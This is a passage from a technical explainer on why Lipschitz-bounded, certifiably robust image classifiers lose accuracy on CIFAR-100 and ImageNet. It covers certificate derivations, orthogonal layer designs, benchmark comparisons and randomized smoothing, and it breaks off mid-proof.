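# Why Lipschitz-bounded networks have struggled to scale to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

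## What does a Lipschitz bound certify, and how are such networks built?

A Lipschitz-bounded neural network has a known limit on how far its output can move relative to how far its input moves. Researchers build image classifiers this way to protect them from adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker has chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Such attacks easily fool ordinary networks. Most defences that only make known attacks harder were shown to work when proposed, then weakened by stronger or better-tuned attacks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. A Lipschitz bound replaces this testing with a proof. After running the network once on an image, one can compute a radius within which no perturbation can change the predicted class.

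Lipschitz bounds have reduced accuracy. Lipschitz-bounded networks do fairly well on small images sorted into ten classes but much worse with a hundred or a thousand classes, and for years adding parameters helped little. Much of the debate about the cause concerns the constraints that every layer must satisfy for the proof to hold.

The limit in question is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

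‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

Distance here is Euclidean (ℓ2), meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. If L is at most 1, the output never changes by more than the input does, and the network is called 1-Lipschitz.

The radius ε is the size of perturbation that a certificate has to cover. Papers on Lipschitz methods usually take ε = 36/255, about 0.141, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation this small can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps or, spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image, change every value by about two thirds of a step.

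Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified robust accuracy (CRA), which some papers call verified robust accuracy, is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation up to ε changes the prediction. CRA requires correctness because a certificate only guarantees that the prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues note, a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified radius. CRA can underestimate robust accuracy, because an image can be safe even when the proof is too weak to show it. The true robust accuracy lies between CRA and the accuracy under the best available attack.

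### From margin to radius

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved how to convert a margin into a certified radius.

Take a 1-Lipschitz network and add a perturbation δ to the image. The list of scores, treated as a vector, moves by a distance of at most ‖δ‖. The worst case is that all of this movement goes into closing the gap between the correct class and one rival. If the correct score falls by a and the rival's rises by b, the gap closes by a + b, and the movement has length √(a² + b²). For a fixed length, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, each ‖δ‖/√2, and the gap then closes by √2 · ‖δ‖. So the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the perturbation.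 The prediction is safe while √2 · ‖δ‖ stays below the margin, which gives

certified radius = margin / √2,

or margin / (√2 · L) for a network with constant L.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network classifies an image correctly with a margin of 0.30. The certified radius is 0.30 / 1.414 = 0.212. The image counts towards CRA at ε = 36/255 (0.141) but not at 72/255 (0.282), which requires a margin of about 0.40.

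A large margin does not guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, around one photograph. The margin starts at 10.2 and reaches zero at a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

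Bounding the last layer separately gives a slightly sharper certificate. If w_i is the weight vector that produces the score of class i, the difference between scores i and j has a Lipschitz bound of ‖w_i − w_j‖ times the bound for the rest of the network. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) use this form in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. When the weight vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is √2 and the two versions give the same certificate.

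Lipschitz bounds are attractive because certifying with them takes little computation. The main alternative, randomized smoothing, averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, not certainty. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second with a Lipschitz bound, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours.

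### Why the bound is only as good as the layers

Everything above assumes that L is known. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, as Wang and Manchester (2023) recall in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, so in practice everyone works with an upper bound. The usual one comes from composition. If one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the pair stretches them by at most 6. For a whole stack,

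L ≤ (norm of layer 1) × (norm of layer 2) × … × (norm of the last layer),

where the norm of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix W can lengthen a vector (its largest singular value, or spectral norm). Biases shift every input alike and drop out.

The product bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. For example, suppose one layer keeps the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 1, so the product bound is 1, but together they shrink every vector to a tenth of its length. A certificate based on the bound is therefore ten times too small. Orthogonal layers, which are linear layers that preserve the length of their input, avoid this problem because they stretch all directions equally. So the product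 bound is close to the true Lipschitz constant only in networks whose layers nearly preserve length.

On a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. With training that took the bound into account, the ratio was 1.4. Leino and colleagues searched their own trained networks for the largest ratio of output change to input change. They reached 83% of the product bound on MNIST (handwritten digits), about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. Such a search can miss the true maximum, so the bounds may be tighter than these figures imply. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the loose bound alone may reduce the certified radius by up to about half.

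### Penalising the bound or building it in

Two established methods keep the product small. The first computes it during training and penalizes the network for it. The second builds every layer so that its norm cannot exceed 1.

GloRo training, from Leino and colleagues, uses a penalty to limit the Lipschitz bound. It estimates each layer's norm by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the layer's matrix, then by the transpose, and rescales it to length one. The vector turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most, and the amount of stretch along it is the norm. Weights change little between training steps, so the program stores the vector and needs only a few iterations each time. The product of the norms then enters the loss through an extra output, which represents the highest score another class could reach after the worst perturbation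 of size ε. Training treats this output as a class that is always wrong. A larger product therefore increases the loss on every image, but no layer has to have norm 1.

Once training is over, the power iteration has to run to convergence because it approaches the norm from below. If it stops too early, the bound is too small, the certified radius is too large, and the guarantee is false. Brau and colleagues report that a formal verification project led by Tobler found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code, which certified images that attacks could still break within the certified radius. The remedy is to bound the norm from above with existing methods. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already derived an error term for power iteration that, with 128 random starting vectors, fails with a probability below one in a trillion.

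Constrained layers make the estimate unnecessary during training. The optimiser adjusts a free matrix V, and a fixed formula turns V into a layer that is 1-Lipschitz for any V. In the table, S stands for V − Vᵀ, I for the identity matrix, σ for the activation function and b for a bias.

| Layer | How it uses the free matrix V | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
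| SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) | W = exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + …, cut off after some terms | Orthogonal, up to the cut-off |
| LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) | W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V, with Newton's method for the inverse root | Orthogonal |
| Cholesky | W = T⁻¹V, where T is lower triangular and TTᵀ = VVᵀ | Orthogonal |
| BRO (block reflector) | W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, with V taller than it is wide | Orthogonal |
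| AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) | W = V D^(−1/2), where the diagonal matrix D holds the sums of absolute values along the rows of VᵀV | Norm at most 1, near orthogonal after training |
| CPL (convex potential layer) | x − (2/‖V‖²) Vᵀσ(Vx + b) | 1-Lipschitz, with activation and skip connection inside |
| SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer) | x − 2V D⁻¹σ(Vᵀx + b), with D as in AOL | As CPL, with a finer scaling |
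| Sandwich | √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where a Cayley transform supplies A and B, and Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix | 1-Lipschitz, with the activation inside |

Cayley and SOC both rely on S being skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it flips its sign. The transpose of exp(S) is then exp(−S), its inverse, and a matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal. BRO reflects the input across a subspace, and reflections preserve length. If V is square, BRO's formula reduces to −I, which leaves nothing to learn. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Cholesky version, which gives the same result as Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, typically takes half as long as Cayley. AOL gives up exact orthogonality to avoid inverting a full matrix.

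Convolutions make this harder. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image, and making the kernel orthogonal does not make the whole operation preserve length. In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) introduced BCOP, which builds orthogonal convolutions from small building blocks. Singla and Feizi (2021), who introduced SOC in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, report that BCOP can represent only a subset of the orthogonal convolutions and needs four times the parameters to represent those.

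Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, used the Fourier transform instead. At each frequency, a convolution that wraps around the image's edges is multiplication by a small square matrix with one row per channel. Making each of these matrices orthogonal and transforming back makes the whole convolution orthogonal. For an image n pixels wide with c channels, this requires inverting n² matrices of size c × c, so the computation grows as n²c³, which is manageable for 32-pixel images.

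The certificate requires only a norm of at most 1, and there is no theoretical answer yet to whether full orthogonality is worth the extra trouble. Li and colleagues trained the same architectures with several ways of enforcing this limit. In layers that divided the kernel by its estimated norm, many singular values had fallen to zero after training, so the layers discarded whole directions of their input. BCOP layers keep every singular value at 1 by construction, and the networks that used them had the highest CRA. Tsuzuku and colleagues had argued against orthogonality because a layer that preserves all lengths cannot damp features that it would do better to ignore, whereas a penalty leaves small singular values alone. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* combines the two approaches, with GloRo for the convolutions and Cholesky for the dense layers at the end.

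Brau and colleagues also describe a newer variant of the hard constraint, in which the optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal as it updates them, without a formula inside the network to make them so.

### MinMax in place of ReLU

Activation functions separate the linear layers. Without them, the network would be a single linear map. The standard choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. It is 1-Lipschitz, so the certificate still holds, but the problem is that its gradient is zero for negative inputs.

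During backpropagation, a 1-Lipschitz layer can preserve or shrink the norm of the loss gradient but cannot increase it. ReLU zeroes the gradient entries where its input is negative. The shrinkage accumulates over many layers, so the trained network is much flatter than its bound allows, which makes its margins small.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) showed how severe the restriction is. Take a network with a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and an activation that acts on each value separately and never decreases. If the gradient of its output has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. ReLU networks of this kind therefore cannot represent even the absolute value |x|, whose slope is always 1 or −1. When Anil and colleagues trained such networks, most ReLU inputs shifted to the positive side, where ReLU returns its input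 unchanged, so the networks kept their slope by becoming closer to linear.

Their replacement sorts values within groups. With groups of two, it outputs the larger and the smaller value of each pair. They called this version MaxMin, though most later papers call it MinMax. Sorting only reorders values, so backpropagating through it reorders the gradient without changing its norm. A network can then compute |x| with no weight matrix exceeding norm 1, by mapping x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting it, subtracting the smaller value from the larger and dividing by √2. If the network applies ReLU instead of sorting, then adds the two outputs and divides by √2, it gets |x|/2, which has half the slope that the bound permits.

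*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also found in experiments that norm-constrained ReLU networks ended with a Lipschitz constant "much smaller than 1" and predicted worse than sorting networks. Li and colleagues tested networks on estimating the distance between two collections of images, a task in which the score rises as the network uses more of its permitted slope. With orthogonal convolutions, MaxMin networks scored 9.91 and ReLU networks 8.28. Almost all Lipschitz-bounded classifiers have since adopted MaxMin. But the objection to ReLU applies only to plain stacks of layers. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function, and CPL and SLL have such connections.

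### Standard parts that drop out

Several components that made ordinary image classifiers successful fit badly with a Lipschitz bound.

Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation over the training data and multiplies it by a learned factor, so it amplifies channels whose standard deviation is small. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that batch normalisation cancelled the limits other methods had put on the norms of the weights. They included its amplification in their bound, but most later designs omit batch normalisation altogether.

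Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window. When the windows don't overlap, it is 1-Lipschitz, so it doesn't weaken the certificate. But it discards the other values, so two images that differ only in those values produce the same output. When the windows overlap, one pixel can feed several outputs, which can raise the bound. For 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, the formula of Tsuzuku and colleagues gives a bound of 2. Li and colleagues switched to invertible downsampling, which keeps every value by moving the four pixels of each 2 × 2 block into four separate channels.

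Attention, the core of the transformer architecture, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It computes weights from its input and then multiplies the input by them, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but none competed with their convolutional network. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can be used but tend to loosen the product bound.

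### The four datasets

Nearly all the evidence on scaling comes from four datasets of labelled colour photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. ImageNet is the large benchmark that researchers used to develop modern image recognition, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of it.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images for evaluation | Resolution in pixels |
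|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 |

CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but ten times the classes, so it has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. ImageNet has nearly 1,300 per class, but each cropped image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image. Lipschitz papers mostly keep ε at 36/255 on all four datasets, while work on randomized smoothing usually reports a radius of 1 on ImageNet, about seven times larger.

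## How large is the shortfall on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet?

At the end of 2025, the best Lipschitz-bounded network trained only on the original images was BRONet, a convolutional network that Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) built from BRO layers in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. It classified about 54% of the CIFAR-100 test set correctly and had a CRA of about 40% at ε = 36/255. On ImageNet the figures were 49% and 38%, and on CIFAR-10 they were 82% and 71%.

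Many published results are higher because the researchers added training images generated by a diffusion model. The two tables below leave those results out to compare networks trained on the same images.

| Network on CIFAR-100 | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | CRA at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 2021 | 21M | 43.3 | 29.2 |
| SOC-20 | 2021 | 27M | 48.3 | 34.4 |
| CPL XL | 2022 | 236M | 47.8 | 33.4 |
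| AOL Large | 2022 | 136M | 43.7 | 33.7 |
| LOT-20 | 2022 | 18M | 48.8 | 35.2 |
| SOC-20+CRC (a later SOC variant) | 2022 | 40M | 51.8 | 38.5 |
| SLL X-Large | 2023 | 236M | 46.5 | 36.5 |
| Sandwich | 2023 | 26M | 46.3 | 35.3 |
| LiResNet | 2023 | 49M | 55.2 | 38.3 |
| LiResNet with Cholesky dense layers (2025 re-run) | 2023 | 83M | 53.0 | 40.2 |
| BRONet-L | 2025 | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 |

The SOC-20 and SLL rows come from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SLL. The first LiResNet row comes from Hu, Zou and colleagues, who designed that network around skip connections with a tight Lipschitz bound. The remaining rows come from the comparison that Lai and colleagues compiled.

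CRA rose by 11 points in four years, but most of the rise came by 2022, when the SOC variant reached 38.5%. The next three years added less than two points. The rise is also measured from a weaker network than necessary. Hu, Zou and colleagues list a BCOP network with 2 million parameters at 31.7% and a Cayley network with 3 million at 31.9%, both higher than the 21-million-parameter Cayley network that usually comes first in such tables.

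Network size explains little of the ranking. Increasing SLL from 41 million parameters to 236 million raised its CRA by 1.8 points. The smallest LiResNet, with 5 million parameters, has a CRA of 36.3%, almost the same as the largest SLL network. BRONet's medium and large versions have 37 million and 68 million parameters, and their CRA differs by 0.1 points. In Wang and Manchester's comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, their Sandwich network with 39 million parameters had a CRA of 24.7%, against roughly 23% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion.

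### The record on ImageNet

Before 2023 nobody had published a deterministic certified accuracy for ImageNet. Hu, Zou and colleagues were the first, with LiResNet, and few have followed.

| Network on ImageNet | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | CRA at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 2023 | 86M | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet with Cholesky dense layers (2025 re-run) | 2023 | 98M | 47.3 | 35.3 |
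| BRONet, standard loss | 2025 | 86M | 48.8 | 36.4 |
| BRONet, logit annealing loss | 2025 | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 |

The large drop in CRA happens between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and CRA doesn't appear to collapse on ImageNet. BRONet's CRA is only 2.6 points lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, although ImageNet has ten times as many classes. Its ImageNet CRA is also well above the 29.0% it reaches on Tiny-ImageNet, which has a fifth as many classes.

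However, the same ε is a weaker requirement on a larger image. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation of 36/255 changes every value by less than a tenth of a step, compared with two thirds of a step on a CIFAR image. Matching the CIFAR figure requires an ε of about 1, the usual radius for randomized smoothing. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that LiResNet has a clean accuracy of 18.8% and a CRA of 14.2% at ε = 1. So at radii that are comparable pixel for pixel, the CRA of the LiResNet design falls from 38.3% on CIFAR-100 to 14.2% on ImageNet. How severe the loss on ImageNet is depends mostly on which radius one thinks matters.

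### Compared with ordinary networks

Ordinary classifiers are far more accurate than Lipschitz-bounded networks on clean images. To filter their generated images, Hu, Leino and colleagues took a ResNeXt-101 already pretrained on 940 million photographs and retrained only its last layer. It reached 86% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on Tiny-ImageNet. In 2023, Hu, Zou and colleagues put the best CIFAR-100 accuracy in the high 90s. The best ImageNet classifiers passed 90% in 2021, also after pretraining on very large collections of other images.

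The Lipschitz-bounded networks in the tables had no such pretraining, so it is fairer to compare them with ordinary networks trained only on the benchmark's own training set. A wide residual network, a 2016 design, reaches about 81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained this way, and a standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76% on ImageNet. BRONet scores roughly 27 points lower on each benchmark.

Part of the 27-point shortfall comes from the plainer architectures that Lipschitz methods have had to use, rather than from the bound itself. Wang and Manchester trained a simple convolutional network without a bound on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and most of their Lipschitz-bounded networks had higher clean accuracy than it did, provided the bound was loose enough. The advantage disappeared when they made the bound too tight.

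### Why published figures disagree

Readers who check these tables against the papers will find different numbers for what looks like the same network, usually because some results use generated data. The 2023 LiResNet has a CIFAR-100 CRA of 38.3% without it and 41.5% with it, and later comparisons often include only the second figure. For the version with Cholesky dense layers, Hu, Leino and colleagues report 50.1% with generated data as their main result and 39.0% without it in an ablation. Lai and colleagues retrained the network without generated data and got 40.2%.

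The original paper reports a CIFAR-100 CRA of 36.5% for SLL X-Large, and the comparison by Lai and colleagues reports 36.7%. On CIFAR-10, the two figures are 65.8% and 64.8%. The model has 236 million parameters on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 billion on Tiny-ImageNet. For SOC-20, several tables cite the 2021 paper for figures of 47.8% and 34.8%, but those come from a 2022 version with a different activation function and an extra loss term.

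Parameter counts for ImageNet are the least reliable. The original paper gives LiResNet 86 million parameters, while Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list it at 51 million. They give 83 million for the version with Cholesky dense layers, and Lai and colleagues give 98 million for their re-run.

A more serious problem is that a few of the layers may not have satisfied the bound that the certificate assumes. Hu, Leino and colleagues found an error in the public SLL code that made the layer non-Lipschitz, and used a corrected version in their own experiments. Lai and colleagues point out that SOC's cut-off can leave its layers slightly above norm 1. They also found that LOT's iterative method can fail to produce an orthogonal matrix from a common random initialisation, even after 50 iterations. Neither group reports how much the published CRA figures would change. Given these uncertainties, a difference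 of less than about one point between two rows means very little.

### Clean errors and missing certificates

The shortfall consists of misclassified images and images classified correctly but without a certificate. On CIFAR-100, BRONet-L misclassifies 45.7% of the test images and leaves another 14.1% correct but uncertified. On ImageNet, the shares are 50.7% and 11.7%. Misclassified images therefore make up about three quarters of the shortfall on CIFAR-100 and four fifths on ImageNet. For LiResNet on ImageNet at ε = 1, they make up nearly all of it, with 81.2% of the images misclassified and only 4.6% correct but uncertified.

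Some of the uncertified images have an adversarial perturbation within the radius, while others are safe but unproven. To separate the two, researchers attack the network and check which predictions change. They usually use AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning for each network. Lai and colleagues ran it on the medium-sized BRONet-M, and subtracting their figures from one another gives the following shares of the test set.

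| Dataset and radius | Wrong without attack (%) | Broken by AutoAttack (%) | Neither broken nor certified (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 18.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 45.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 72/255 | 45.7 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 108/255 | 45.7 | 18.8 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 59.0 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 29.2 |

The fourth column shows the most a perfect certificate could add to this network's CRA. A stronger attack might break some of the images counted there, so the real gain could be smaller. At 36/255 on CIFAR-100, perfect certification would raise CRA from 40.0% to at most 47.3%.

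Other networks show a similar gap. On CIFAR-100, SLL X-Large has a CRA of 36.5% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 42.7%, a difference of 6.2 points. For LiResNet with Cholesky dense layers, trained with generated data, the corresponding figures are 50.1% and 55.5%. The gap widens at larger radii. At ε = 1 on CIFAR-100, SLL X-Large certifies 10.4% of the images while 19.5% withstand AutoAttack, so the certificate may miss almost half of the robust predictions. Neither Lai and colleagues nor Hu, Leino and colleagues report accuracy under AutoAttack for ImageNet.

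This comparison is valid only if both figures come from the same trained network, and in one widely copied set of numbers they don't. Wang and Manchester report 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and a CRA of 35.3% for Sandwich networks on CIFAR-100, but this 13-point gap is between two different networks. The one they attacked had a Lipschitz bound of 2, normalised inputs and a clean accuracy of 57.5%. For certification, they trained a network without input normalisation and with a different last layer, and its clean accuracy was 46.3%. Hu, Leino and colleagues reuse the AutoAttack figures in a table where the difference in training is easy to miss.

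The loss from certification is larger than the seven points in the fourth column, because training a network to produce large margins also lowers its clean accuracy. LiResNet's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 45.6% in the version for 36/255 and 18.8% in the version for ε = 1. On CIFAR-10, the networks that Hu, Leino and colleagues report have clean accuracies of 87.0% for a radius of 0.25 and 68.1% for a radius of 1. AOL and CPL differ in the same way on CIFAR-100. Their CRA at 36/255 is nearly identical, but CPL has four more points of clean accuracy, while AOL certifies 20.7% of the images at 108/255 and CPL only 12.6%. Some of the clean errors therefore result from training for robustness, even though they are counted in a different column. A tighter bound might remove part of them, because training could then reach the same certified radius while constraining the network less. An attack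 on a finished network can't measure that potential gain.

### The charge of underfitting

If most of the loss consists of plain mistakes, the networks may be too weak to learn even their training images. This problem, called underfitting, has become the standard complaint about Lipschitz methods. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, citing the 2023 LiResNet paper, write that the models often underfit even small datasets such as CIFAR-100 and that their performance drops markedly on ImageNet.

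Hu, Zou and colleagues report that clean accuracy and CRA on test images both level off as they add blocks to the network. They note that certified accuracy is far below 100%, although in principle a classifier could be both correct and robust on these datasets, and they suggest lack of capacity as one possible reason. Testing for underfitting requires accuracy on training images, which they don't report. A plateau in test accuracy can't show whether a network underfits, because a network that has memorised its training set also stops improving on new images.

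Hu, Leino and colleagues put this more strongly. Describing the 2023 results, they write that beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels the network's capacity is "not even enough to overfit the training dataset of CIFAR-10". In their conclusion, they call limited capacity a significant problem of existing Lipschitz models. They don't report training accuracy either. In their experiments, large dense layers and generated data raise test CRA, which is consistent with underfitting but doesn't prove it.

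Some indirect evidence supports this. Hu, Zou and colleagues mention that with a stricter version of their loss, they had to weaken the data augmentation (random distortions of the training images) or reduce the training radius to avoid underfitting. They observed this directly in training, but they give no figures for it and they rejected that version of the loss. The observation also suggests that whether a network underfits depends on how hard the researchers have made the training task.

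Lai and colleagues come closest to publishing a measurement on training images. They plotted the margins of a Lipschitz-bounded network on its training set and found none above 2.0, even when they increased the reward for large margins. They interpreted this as a sign of limited capacity. But certifying an image at 36/255 takes a margin of only about 0.20 in a 1-Lipschitz network, a tenth of that ceiling. The ceiling shows that such networks cannot enlarge margins without limit, but it gives little evidence about whether they can certify their training images at the radius everyone reports.

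The same papers also contain signs of overfitting. Hu, Zou and colleagues call Tiny-ImageNet easy to overfit and added another kind of augmentation to prevent it. Lai and colleagues restricted their layers on that dataset for the same reason. Hu, Leino and colleagues report overfitting when they trained on generated images alone, and even Hu, Hu and Fredrikson saw CRA fall on small datasets as they enlarged their networks, which they attribute to robust overfitting. The claim that Lipschitz networks underfit is therefore too broad. The people who trained the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks of 2023 report underfitting in those networks, which is plausible, but they published no numbers to support it.

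The second part of the complaint has better support, since the measured 14.2% at ε = 1 is low. At ε = 36/255, "markedly" is harder to defend because the CRA on ImageNet is close to that on CIFAR-100.

### What randomized smoothing reaches

Randomized smoothing, a different certification method, shows how much certified accuracy is possible on the same images. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to copies of an image and predicts the label that a base classifier, which can be any ordinary network, gives to most of them. If that label has probability p under the noise, the prediction cannot change within a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

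Hu, Leino and colleagues were the first to compare the two families directly on CIFAR-10. The last row is their own network, which used generated data.

| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, original method (2019) | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training (2019) | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (2022) | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
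| LiResNet with Cholesky dense layers | 69.5 | 52.2 | 41.7 | 35.1 |

The Lipschitz-bounded network beats the original smoothing method at every radius. It trails the best smoothing result by 10 to 13 points at the three smaller radii and by about 5 points at ε = 1.

On ImageNet the difference is much larger. Hu, Zou and colleagues acknowledge, without giving figures, that smoothing certifies more images than LiResNet at the same radius. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, who introduced the diffusion denoiser in 2022, certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 54% at a radius of 1. LiResNet certified 14.2% at a radius of 1, about 40 points lower. The comparison favours smoothing somewhat, because Carlini and colleagues combined a ready-made diffusion model with a ready-made classifier trained on additional data. They also tested only 1,000 images, or 2% of the validation set.

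The smoothing papers tested so few images because the usual procedure runs the base classifier about 100,000 times to certify each one. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run, and Hu, Zou and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in under a minute.

Smoothing also has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, and researchers usually allow a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high and the certificate false. The number of runs grows slowly as this error rate falls, although Hu, Zou and colleagues write that it grows exponentially. If all n noisy copies get the same label and the permitted error rate is α, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). So n only has to double to keep the same bound when α is cut from one in a thousand to one in a million. The remaining objections are the computation needed for the first 100,000 runs and the fact that no number of runs brings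 the error rate to zero.

Deterministic certificates can also be wrong, because their proofs assume exact real numbers while computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified Lipschitz certifier. An adversary who controls a network's weights can exploit rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray proposes separately bounding how far rounding can move the outputs. The accuracy figures for Lipschitz-bounded networks do not include that correction.

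### A smoothed classifier is also Lipschitz

Smoothing is related to Lipschitz-bounded networks because applying Φ⁻¹ to the averaged classifier's probabilities gives a Lipschitz function, even if the base classifier has no Lipschitz bound.

To see why, take the probability p that the noisy copies get a certain label. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The base classifier assigns the label to some region of the space of images, and p is the share of the cloud inside that region. Among all regions with the same share, the one that loses most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the cloud moving directly away from it. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.) Only the direction of δ then matters, and along it the cloud is an ordinary bell curve. If p was Φ(t) before the move, it is Φ(t − ‖δ‖/σ) afterwards.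 In the worst case, then, Φ⁻¹(p) falls by ‖δ‖/σ, and by the same argument it can rise by no more than that. If each class i gets the score

s_i = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_i),

every score changes by at most ‖δ‖, so every score is a 1-Lipschitz function of the image.

The certificate then has almost the same form as for a Lipschitz-bounded network. The winning score can fall by at most ‖δ‖ while a rival rises by at most ‖δ‖, so the prediction can't change if ‖δ‖ is less than half the margin. The margin is divided by 2 instead of √2 because the bound applies to each score separately, not to the whole vector of scores at once as in a 1-Lipschitz network.

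The classifier of Carlini and colleagues has a 1-Lipschitz score for every class, and it certifies about 54% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, subject to the small error rate. Functions with this constraint can therefore separate a thousand classes far better than LiResNet does, so the constraint alone can't explain a CRA of 14.2%. However, the smoothed function is an average over noisy images, and nobody computes it exactly. Its existence doesn't show that a stack of norm-bounded layers could compute anything close to it in a single pass, or that training would find the weights.

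## Does the norm constraint limit what the network can represent?

A common explanation for the low accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks is that the norm constraint prevents them from representing a good classifier. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this belief, quoting a 2018 paper by Huster, Chiang and Chadha which said that "representational limitations" might keep Lipschitz methods from handling more complicated problems.

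The norm constraint could limit the network because no 1-Lipschitz function classifies the images well, because norm-bounded layers cannot compute the functions that do, or because computing them takes more parameters than researchers have used. Randomized smoothing is evidence against the first possibility, and a short proof rules it out for training images.

### A function that certifies every training image

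Take two classes, and let A and B be the sets of their training images. Suppose that every image in A lies at least 2r from every image in B. Write d(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest image in A, and define

g(x) = (d(x, A) − d(x, B)) / 2.

The classifier predicts B where g is positive and A where it is negative.

By the triangle inequality, moving from x to x′ changes the distance to any fixed image by at most ‖x − x′‖. The same bound holds for d(x, A) and d(x, B). In the worst case, one rises while the other falls and their difference changes by 2‖x − x′‖, so dividing by 2 makes g 1-Lipschitz.

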